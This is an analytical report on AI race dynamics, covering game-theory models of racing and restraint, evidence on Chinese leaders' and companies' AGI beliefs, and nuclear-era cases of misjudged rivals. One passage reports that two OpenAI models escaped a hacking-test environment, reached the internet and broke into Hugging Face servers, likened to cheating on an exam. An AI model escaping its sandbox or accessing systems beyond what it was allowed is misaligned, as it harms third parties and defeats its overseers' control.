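Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the size of the danger makes no difference once the race is under way. If whoever deploys AGI first has a 20% chance of ruining everybody, a state that waits still faces that 20%, because its rival will deploy instead, and it also gives up the prize. The risk is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters along the way wouldn't stop the race either, since the winner would still take everything.

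The cancellation depends on a state believing that its rival will deploy anyway and no more safely. If the state thinks its own restraint would make the rival wait or take more care, waiting reduces the chance of ruin and the cancellation fails. Tan contrasts this result with a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race starts and cooperation can hold if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Another RAND study, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), similarly suggests that dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. How much shared fear helps seems to depend on whether each side still believes the other can be persuaded to stop.

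### Trust that the other side will stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the closest recent model of doubt about a rival's thinking, is about that belief. In the model, two firms keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. As long as the more advanced firm keeps going, a disaster could happen at any time and end both firms' profits. Once the danger is high enough compared with the gains, each firm wants to stop, provided the other stops too.

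If each firm knows that its rival is rational and sees immediately when the rival stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit. They may go further if a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay, and suspects that the rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. *Trust* is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. At high levels, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

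The trust required can be surprisingly low. In the paper's worked example, with an average delay of two time units, disaster is inevitable only if each firm thinks the other has less than about a 9% chance of being willing to stop. Above about 17%, the firms are in the high-trust zone. But the example uses a technology whose danger clearly outweighs the gains from continuing, so a firm gains a lot if its rival does stop. A less obviously dangerous technology would require more trust.

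Faster detection does not always help. A firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for proof before stopping, and if both firms wait, neither stops. In the worked case, with trust at about 8%, shortening the detection delay first eliminates the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. It becomes worthwhile for one firm to stop first and let the other follow only when detection is about four times faster.

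A "crazy" firm in this model need not represent an irrational actor. A government that believed in the prize but had never taken the danger seriously would look the same to its rival. Assuming that the rival fully understands the stakes is reassuring here, because it means the rival also has a reason to stop. In the two-team illustration, the same assumption pushed the leader to cut corners, because only the laggard's awareness of the prize was in doubt, not its awareness of the danger.

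But more fear doesn't always slow a race. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which the danger persists after the firms stop, as it might if dangerous models remained in use. Firms then stop only if continuing would make the danger grow, and a high but steady level of danger prolongs the race because the firms have less of a future left to protect.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a follow-up by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of getting ahead of that research is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint from a level start is not. If the risk is high, only pacing remains an equilibrium. In between, both are possible. Firms in the model can also hide their internal progress until they deploy it. The longer it stays hidden, the bigger the lead a cheating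 firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder restraint is to sustain. This matters for AI companies, which may use their best models internally for months before outsiders see them.

A rival may also be unsure what a winner would do with its victory. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state on its way to a decisive advantage, whose rival doesn't know whether it would use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The leading state tries to prove that it would hold back, whereas in older models of this type states try to prove that they would fight. If it succeeded, the rival would have less to fear from losing, and this would lower what Armstrong and colleagues call its enmity.

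### What the models leave out

Knowing a rival's capability is different from knowing its beliefs. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information means that each side knows how good the other is at building the technology. The US government can learn roughly this about China by testing Chinese AI models. Test scores don't show whether officials in Beijing think AI will decide the balance of power, so we can't assume that the findings on secrecy and openness also apply to a rival's understanding of the stakes. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest partly addressing this by letting each state in the model hold its own view of how decisive the race is. They expect that a state that thought the race was mostly luck might still cut corners if it believed its rival thought otherwise.

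Most of these models also use fixed payoffs, so they leave out *attention hazard*, the risk that warning about something or restricting it alerts a rival that it is worth pursuing.

Suppose, in the same illustration, that a chip ban lengthens the leader's lead from 0.3 to 0.4. If the laggard was already certain to be aware of the stakes, the leader can raise its safety from 0.6 to 0.8, and the risk of disaster halves from 40% to 20%. Now suppose the laggard had only a 20% chance of being aware, and the ban raises that to 60%. Before the ban, the leader could stay fully safe, with a 6% risk of disaster. Afterwards it does better to cut its safety to 0.8, and the risk rises to 20%. The leader's expected payoff also falls, from 0.87 to 0.80, despite its longer lead. These numbers are invented, and a ban that raised the laggard's awareness less or lengthened the lead more could still be beneficial.

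Competitors in these models rarely learn about the danger as they go. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team knows from the start exactly how much risk each safety level carries, and the firms in *Racing to Ruin* know how the danger grows with the technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is an exception. It examines when states will deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks, and finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Stafford and Trager's related model, in *The IAEA Solution*, covers pacts in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up the dangerous one. But a government that had dismissed the risk would have to discover that the technology was dangerous all along, which is different from learning how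 to make it safer.

In the basic race models, everyone is already competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's budget, so states can't choose whether to take part. They propose a version in which states choose how much to spend and may stay out altogether, as most countries have done with nuclear weapons. A model of that kind could be used to study whether a restriction would draw an inattentive government into the race.

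## What China's leaders and AI companies appear to believe

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI is now "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders care about most. Specialists disagree about what those leaders expect it to become. Some think the government wants AI in every factory and hospital, while others think it is steadily organising itself to build AGI. Much of this debate rests on documents from 2025 and earlier, but during 2026 both the Communist Party's press and the heads of Chinese AI companies began to talk about AI differently.

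### The Party press on losing control

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

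According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is ambiguous, as jacquesthibs also notes. It can mean an intelligence explosion, which is runaway self-improvement, but some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst", which could just be a period of fast progress. The rest of the article fits the stronger meaning better. Qing Yuan names AI's capacity to improve itself as the first obstacle to governing it, and adds that advanced agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, already show signs of continuous self-evolution.

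A few months earlier, Party publications had treated the subject quite differently. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays published in June in Hongqi Wengao, another Party theory magazine, includes Yang Jianlei's argument that AI is a tool of production and not "digital life". Yang blamed panic about machines replacing people on ignorance of the technology, and warned that such confusion could lead to strategic misjudgements. On 17 July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a good horse. Two days later, Qiushi's commentary on that remark, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), illustrated the risks with biased algorithms, filter bubbles and the misuse of data, but did not mention AI escaping control.

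An accident at OpenAI may have helped to change the tone. In July two of its models escaped a closed environment for testing their hacking skills, reached the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) compared them to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July. Zhong reported that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk. In November Qing Yuan asserted the danger outright in the journal itself. The sequence shows what editors at the Party's main journal became willing to publish, but not that anyone changed their mind, since the writers are different.

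Chinese scientists had raised the danger in official media before. In February, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed superintelligence with a *People's Daily* commentator. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran the interview under the heading "Better slow than sorry". But Zeng was giving a scientist's opinion, which carries less political weight than an unsigned or house-style article in *Qiushi*.

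It is much less clear that policy has changed. As jacquesthibs points out, some may read the November article as only the journal's own view. The warning takes up one sentence of a long text, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan calls for red lines and continued human control of AI, but also for room for industry to experiment, and does not propose slowing down. Qing Yuan would begin international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and disaster relief. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion was imminent would probably not start there, although Qing Yuan's stated reason is that rival blocs are unlikely to reach a full consensus soon.

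Beijing has other reasons to publicise the danger. Zhong used OpenAI's accident to argue that America's market-led approach neglects safety, and Qing Yuan accused unnamed countries of eroding trust with unilateral export controls. Yet as recently as September, when many in Silicon Valley were talking about AI destroying humanity, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times. Perhaps Beijing accepts the danger but doesn't want American companies to define it, or perhaps different parts of the state disagree. Propaganda for foreigners at best partly explains the *Qiushi* article, since the journal's core readers are Party officials.

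Xi's own words are milder but carry more authority. In the July speech he called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems so that AI "always remains under human control", in ChinaTalk's translation. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' reactions, contrasted the speech with Western safety debates, which emphasise existential risks from superintelligence. The *Qiushi* article narrowed that contrast four months later. The speech and the article make it hard to argue that the leadership has never considered losing control of AI, but they show very little about how much growth it would give up to prevent that.

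### Xi's view of the prize

Xi has spoken of AI as a prize for much longer. In 2018 he told the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, that AI was a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he used a phrase about AI that the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* translates in one place as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and in another as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". The second translation is closer to the Chinese (占领先机、赢得优势), which contains no word for "decisive". The Chinese phrase expresses a wish to get ahead early, and a Chinese leader could use it about other industries, such as electric cars.

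Sheehan's account is consistent with this milder version. He told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a technology that enables a huge number of industries. Americans tend to ask whether every safety incident or mathematical breakthrough means that AGI is close, but Sheehan thinks China's political leaders are not already inclined to that conclusion.

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo used the term AGI in a call to develop the technology and build an "innovation ecosystem" around it. In ChinaTalk's staged debate of early 2025, the Believer takes this as a shift towards serious long-term ambitions. The Skeptic replies that the Chinese term is ambiguous and that the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, explained it as general-purpose AI a couple of months later. The article referred to the Politburo meeting and distinguished specialised AI from systems that can do many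 different tasks. Party media often clarify brief announcements like this, so the Skeptic's reading is more convincing.

That settles only what the phrase meant in 2023. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the same newspaper of a transition from "weak AI to strong AI" and called the technology a commanding height in great-power competition. The Skeptic instead cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's remark that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition", which the Believer dismisses as diplomacy. China's leaders have evidently heard the argument that AI offers a very large prize. None of these statements shows that they accept the strict version of that argument, in which the winner can dominate everyone else.

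### One plan, two readings

The most important policy document is just as ambiguous. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an "AI+" campaign, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The plus sign stands for the fields officials want to combine with AI, such as manufacturing, scientific research or public administration.

Readers who think Beijing has priorities other than AGI take the name "AI+" literally. ChinaTalk's Skeptic joked that, at an earlier stage of the campaign, it meant AI plus "literally anything but AGI". In an argument Rinehart presented in October 2025, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng likewise describes AI+ as a practical path that favours specialised systems with tangible returns over speculative breakthroughs.

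The Jamestown Foundation reads the same plan as a commitment to AGI. It cites the State Council's calls for large models for scientific research, "AI-native enterprises" and agents throughout the economy, and concludes that the council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark of modernisation.

Each of those phrases fits either reading. Officials would ask for agents in factories and clinics whether they wanted cheaper steel and shorter hospital queues or expected the agents to become capable of nearly any job. The plan's promised "revolutionary leap in productive forces" is ordinary Marxist language for a big rise in output, but it could also describe the arrival of AGI. Jamestown's conclusion depends heavily on the word "effectively", because none of the passages it quotes from the plan contains the term AGI.

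Jamestown's better argument is that adoption and frontier research support each other. Widespread use brings economic growth and political legitimacy while research continues, so the AI+ adoption campaign isn't a sign that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. This is a fair objection, but if adoption is compatible with both views, it isn't evidence for Jamestown's view either. Pooling the country's best chips in one project would be better evidence for that view.

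ChinaTalk found no such project in early 2025 and judged that the Skeptic had won the argument about government policy. The state's earlier AI "megaproject" had cost only about $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects. In June 2026, Yang still counted the state's ability to concentrate resources among China's advantages, but recommended an economical path so that the country would not have to rely on simply adding more chips and electricity.

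Jamestown's most direct evidence comes from local governments. Beijing's city government backed an institute for AGI in 2020, and in 2023 it announced measures to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI". In 2025 Shanghai launched a programme that divided AGI into subfields, including robotics and brain-inspired systems. These governments use the term openly and fund work under that name. The Skeptic answers that the details of these policies are mostly about health care, urban management and self-driving cars, and that the policies resemble the usual competition among Chinese regions for a favoured industry more than preparation for a machine that can outthink people.

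The ministries' conduct suggests more worry about misuse and disorder than about rogue AI. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for the internet regulator's permission to release it to the public. At a June 2025 meeting to plan the spread of large models through manufacturing, the industry ministry also ordered work on detecting deepfakes. A government in a desperate race would be less likely to accept a delay like ERNIE's, though that case is now three years old.

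### The companies

Company founders have been much more explicit. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Eddie Wu of Alibaba reasoned that wages make up half of world output, so a machine able to do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Wu clearly believes in a commercial prize, but he did not suggest that Alibaba's success would leave other countries defenceless. Some executives were less enthusiastic. Baidu's Robin Li said that the most powerful AI of the time was far from AGI, and Li Kaifu's company 01.AI backed away from building foundation models, the large general models on which other products run.

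In 2026, discussion turned to recursive self-improvement. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, while Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The Tencent remark could mean that self-improvement is an obvious next step or that it is nothing to get excited about. Z.ai's goal is more informative because it specifies a line of research, and outsiders can later see whether the company pursued it. According to Thompson, Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI.

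Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies are more committed to AGI and self-improvement than most people believe. Chorzempa admits he is an outlier, and part of the evidence comes from earnings calls, where executives have a reason to promote their companies' shares. But the newer statements support his view better than those from 2025 did.

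Brookings describes Chinese AI companies as generally uninterested in AGI as a turning point in history, and treats Wu and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as exceptions. The companies compete on efficiency, for example by storing the numbers inside a model at lower precision so that it needs less memory. They also compete on adoption by giving models away, and their models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Chinese developers are putting AI into physical products too, such as cars, phones and humanoid robots.

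Most of this behaviour is compatible with wanting AGI. A laboratory short of chips will work on efficiency whatever its goal, and Brookings names US export controls as one of the causes. But many Chinese companies have more ordinary motives. The American researcher Nathan Lambert visited laboratories in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in April 2026, including those of the delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi. Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026), a Chinese account of the trip, explains that such companies build their own models because they want to own the technology behind their products instead of renting it. The number of Chinese companies training large models is therefore a poor measure of how many believe in AGI.

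There is less evidence that company leaders fear losing control of AI. Tang Jie of Z.ai has spoken of research on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems smarter than people. Chorzempa's impression is that most Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, who think American companies will do the hard work on alignment and security and expect to be able to use the results. A company with this attitude might take the danger seriously and still spend almost nothing on reducing it.

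### Why low spending is a poor sign of low belief

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones, but because chips are scarce, their spending is a poor guide to what they expect from AI. Suppose a company can obtain only $10 billion worth of suitable chips in a year. It will spend $10 billion whether it has modest hopes for AI and wants $12 billion worth, or is convinced that AGI is close and wants $60 billion worth. Its spending therefore shows only that it wanted at least $10 billion worth.

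Lambert found widespread anxiety about such a shortage. Most of the teams depended on Nvidia chips for training. Huawei's chips were good enough to run finished models but could not support large-scale training, so spending more on them would not have solved the problem. The shortage also made it harder for the teams to try new designs that might fail.

A shortage of chips can't explain the underused clusters that ChinaTalk's Skeptic described, and money was short too. Alibaba invested about $1 billion in Moonshot, while Microsoft put some $14 billion into OpenAI. Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick profits. Their caution is reasonable evidence that they doubted AGI, at least until DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Allen Zhu, a venture capitalist who had called believers in AGI "delusional", then said that DeepSeek was almost making him a believer. It is often better to compare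 a company's spending with its own past than with American spending. Alibaba planned to invest more in the three years from 2025 than it had spent on capital projects in the previous ten.

The government's handling of imports is harder to explain by scarcity. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing restricted imports to favour its own chipmakers, according to Brookings. This suggests that officials expected a long contest or didn't trust Washington to keep allowing sales.

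Scarcity can also shape the beliefs themselves. Yang concedes that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, then argues that outside pressure will push it towards something better than brute-force computing. This may be true, but people who depend on others for chips would also like to believe it. Qian, whom Thompson quotes, suspects that each country pictures AGI in terms of what it already has, which is robots and factories in China and abundant chips in America. If Chinese developers could buy all the chips they wanted, some of their doubts about enormous data centres might disappear.

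### Which beliefs the evidence supports

The table gives a judgement on each of the four beliefs, with the confidence that the public evidence allows.

| Belief | Top leadership | Ministries and local governments | AI company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI is near | Unknown | Probably not, low confidence | Yes at several laboratories, moderate confidence |
| The prize | A large one, high confidence; a decisive one, little evidence | An industrial one, high confidence | A commercial one, high confidence |
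| The danger | Yes, moderate confidence; weight in decisions unknown | Misuse, high confidence; loss of control, little evidence | A few founders, low to moderate confidence |
| The rival | America wants to hold China back, high confidence | Little separate evidence | American laboratories lead and others can follow, moderate confidence |

The largest gap in the evidence is when China's leaders expect AGI. Xi could consider AI enormously important and possibly dangerous but not expect AGI until 2045, and the AI+ plan and the *Qiushi* article might read exactly as they do now. On present evidence, the leadership looks more like a government that treats AI as a vital industry and is increasingly worried about control than one that is racing to AGI.

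A government can also seek dominance without AGI. Di compares the spread of open Chinese models through the developing world to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. Leaders who thought this way would compete hard for users and technical standards, and might regard America's data centres as a bad investment.

Chinese writers fairly consistently portray the United States as obstructive and careless. Qing Yuan complains of countries that split the global supply chain and form exclusive clubs, and Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) quotes Xi's line that AI should be a symphony and not one country's solo. Zhong adds that the American approach pays too little attention to safety. This portrayal is different from a belief that the United States is close to a decisive advantage, but it is still discouraging for mutual restraint. In the race models, a state that expects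 its rival to press ahead regardless gains little by waiting, however much it fears the technology.

The same reasoning appears inside the companies. In September a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates parts of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and expected AI to match that skill within a year. Liu kept working anyway, expecting that other companies would otherwise build the same models and end Liu's career just the same. Liu also did not trust Anthropic and OpenAI to make the most advanced AI open and cheap for everyone. One employee may not be typical, but Liu joined what the post calls a "cruel arms race" because of what competitors were doing, and apparently not in the hope of winning a prize.

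## Earlier weapons programmes in which a rival was misjudged

For several twentieth-century weapons programmes, historians can compare what officials believed about a rival with what the rival was doing, which nobody can yet do for Chinese AI. Officials were sometimes right about what a rival understood but badly wrong about what it would do. They misjudged its *capability* (what it was able to build) and its *intention* (what it had decided to build).

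### The German bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and published the finding almost immediately. Physicists in several countries soon saw that fission might set off a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. Scientists who had fled Nazi Europe feared that Germany would build one first, and in August 1939 two of them, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, warned President Roosevelt.

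The warning achieved little by itself. As Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the American work made little progress for years under a badly run committee with few resources. In 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to ask why nobody had responded to a British report that a bomb was practical. He found that the committee's head had filed the report without showing it to the scientists. After the British results convinced the US government, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three.

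Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, finds that American fear of Germany peaked in mid-1942. As the Americans became surer that they could build a bomb, they worried more that the Germans were already building one. On 22 June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, called for faster work because "we dare not discount their knowledge". He reasoned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they would be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as American ones, which also helped his case for speeding up.

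The assumption was largely correct. According to Wellerstein, the Germans had recognised the same possibilities at the same time, although Ord thinks they probably missed one idea essential to a uranium bomb. But they judged the task harder and riskier than the Americans did. Earlier that June the physicists had briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who concluded that Germany could not have a bomb in time for the war. Germany kept a modest programme of reactor research and, underestimating American capability, thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. The Americans were therefore right about what Germany knew but wrong about what it intended to do.

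The Allies discovered the mistake gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. The British could easily account for the movements of its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the industrial effort that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but would not accept this as final while any real doubt remained. Failing to find a programme doesn't prove that there isn't one, but hardly any evidence could have met his standard before Germany surrendered.

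In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that America was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he used the past tense, telling some of them that it had been in one. By November Samuel Goudsmit had inspected captured laboratories and papers as scientific head of the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies into Europe. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

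Work on the American bomb continued anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined only to deter Hitler, sailed home to Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He was the only scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory to leave at that point. In *Rotblat Account*, he lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat also recalled, forty years later, that General Groves had remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets.

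Secrecy also made it harder for doubts to spread. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so his colleagues heard that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that so few people in the laboratory questioned whether to continue.

Fear of Germany had helped to start the project, but by 1944 the project no longer depended on it. Without that fear, the United States might have built the bomb years later, and nobody can say how many. Preparing for a German bomb was reasonable given what the Americans knew in 1942, but they did little to find out more, which is harder to excuse. Compton had asked for better intelligence in his memo, though Groves did not set up a dedicated group until late 1943. Ord is surprised that the Allies apparently spied so little on the German programme when they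 went to great lengths to sabotage the heavy water plants that supplied it.

### Secrecy about fission

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. After news of fission broke in January 1939, he tried to persuade other physicists to stop publishing on it, mainly to keep the idea of a bomb from Germany. Enrico Fermi, in New York, reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in March and April it published measurements showing that a chain reaction was possible. On 29 April, a week after the second paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

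Szilard had more success later. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his work on using graphite in reactors, and stopped another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. Eventually the US government began to withhold important atomic results systematically.

Rivals could learn from this silence. Ord writes that in 1940 the Soviets realised that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started to disappear from the journals. In the best-known example, from early 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery about fission that he had helped to make. He found no response and almost nothing else on fission, and the leading American specialists seemed to have stopped publishing. Flyorov concluded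 that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

Flyorov's inference was right but probably made less difference than the story suggests. The British official John Cairncross had passed Moscow a summary of the British report on the bomb in September 1941. By early 1942, according to Ord, Soviet spies had learned that America, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. The silence in the journals therefore confirmed what Soviet intelligence already knew from better sources. Even so, the Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, partly because the country was fighting for survival. It expanded dramatically only after Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work.

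The Americans stopped publishing fission research to keep it from Germany, but the gap in the journals alerted the Soviet Union. German physicists could have noticed the gap too, yet German officials continued to think an American bomb very unlikely. The United States may not have been able to avoid the problem, because continuing to publish would have given away the results.

Publication didn't always inform rivals. In 1940, American physicists published an article reporting the creation of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The Soviets overlooked it for three years, until their spies told them about plutonium. By contrast, they learned from a deletion in the Smyth Report, the official account of the atomic bomb project that the US government released in August 1945. The first version mistakenly included a sentence about a problem with reactors, which the censors removed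 from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and concluded from the deletion that the problem was important.

### The Soviet bomb

American officials knew that Stalin wanted a bomb, but most thought it would take him much longer than it did. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, came closer when they advised in September 1944 that a technically capable country could catch up in three or four years. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) later considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date, but thought mid-1953 the most likely.

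The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later the CIA was still circulating its estimate that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953, apparently because its analysts had not heard that an American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the test. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

The mistake was to underestimate Soviet capability, and Groves in particular made it partly because he trusted an American restriction on uranium supplies. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. But low-grade ore was too abundant for the monopoly to last, and Soviet troops had seized uranium in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, said the captured uranium brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year.

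The Soviets also benefited from spying. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave them detailed documents on the design of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. If so, it would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without spies, still well before the date the CIA thought most likely.

In February 1945 the Soviets learned of the attempt to corner the ore, probably from the British diplomat Donald Maclean. In Ord's view, this gave them evidence that their allies were acting against them. They already had a bomb programme, so the discovery affected their view of American intentions more than their interest in the weapon.

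American officials expected a long monopoly on atomic weapons, so they had little reason to make concessions on international control, though Stalin's distrust might have wrecked an agreement anyway. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949 surprised them, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that partly used fusion the next year.

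Key ideas leaked from the wartime programmes within about two months to two years. Ord infers that AI developers who plan to build powerful systems first, then use their lead to make those systems safe, might not have enough time for the safety work. He concedes that Soviet spying may have succeeded because of unusual conditions, such as sympathy for communism in British universities.

### The missile gap

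In the late 1950s the United States made almost the reverse of that mistake. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later a panel of experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which warned that the country might soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. With enough ICBMs, the Soviet Union could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

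Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later recalled the forecasts that he and his colleagues had worked from. They were far too high, as the official estimates of 1961 gradually acknowledged:

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| Air Force and CIA forecasts of about 1958, for 1960–61 | Several hundred missiles |
| Official estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
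| Official estimate, September 1961, after satellite photographs | 10–25 launchers |
| Number found, as Ellsberg recalled it | 4 missiles |

The United States had about 40 ICBMs by then, so there was indeed a gap of about ten to one, but in America's favour.

American analysts were roughly right about what the Soviet Union could build, but they wrongly assumed that a government able to build a first-strike force would do so. The Soviet Union had a working ICBM before the United States did, and Ellsberg thought it could have built many more in the years that followed. But that first model was cumbersome and expensive, and Soviet leaders chose to wait for better ones. Ellsberg concluded that they had passed up their only real chance to build a first-strike force, which undermined the premise that they were bent on world conquest.

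The United States continued its missile build-up after correcting its overestimate of Soviet missile numbers. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In October 1961 his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told the public that the United States was well ahead, but the administration still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians often count Soviet inferiority in long-range missiles among Khrushchev's reasons for placing shorter-range ones in Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union then built up its own ICBM force during the 1960s, so the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead may have helped to cause an arms race.

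Political scientists call a build-up that is "poorly matched to its security environment" *suboptimal arming*. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, co-written by Haydn Belfield in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns against repeating this mistake whenever someone claims that a rival is racing ahead in an important technology. The missile gap was one instance, and there was another a few years earlier, when American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of a type of long-range bomber. The Soviet Union eventually built only 93.

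Soviet leaders made a similar mistake about the United States. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. At least partly because they suspected that the Americans were cheating, Soviet officials secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. They faced the same problem as Groves, because a rival that has stopped has no easy way to prove it.

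### Warnings that drew attention

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to its military commander about chemical and biological weapons. The *Wall Street Journal* recovered the letter from a computer after the fall of the Taliban, and Bergen's *The Osama bin Laden I Know* reproduces an extract. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, for all the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", because Americans kept worrying aloud about how easy they were to make.

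This is an example of attention hazard. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines this as a case where drawing attention to "particularly potent or relevant ideas or data" makes harm more likely, even if the information is already public. An adversary must search many possible ways to do harm for the best ones, and a public debate about a country's greatest weakness shortens that search. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts at concealment can have the same effect, since an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. Soviet readers of the Smyth Report made that inference.

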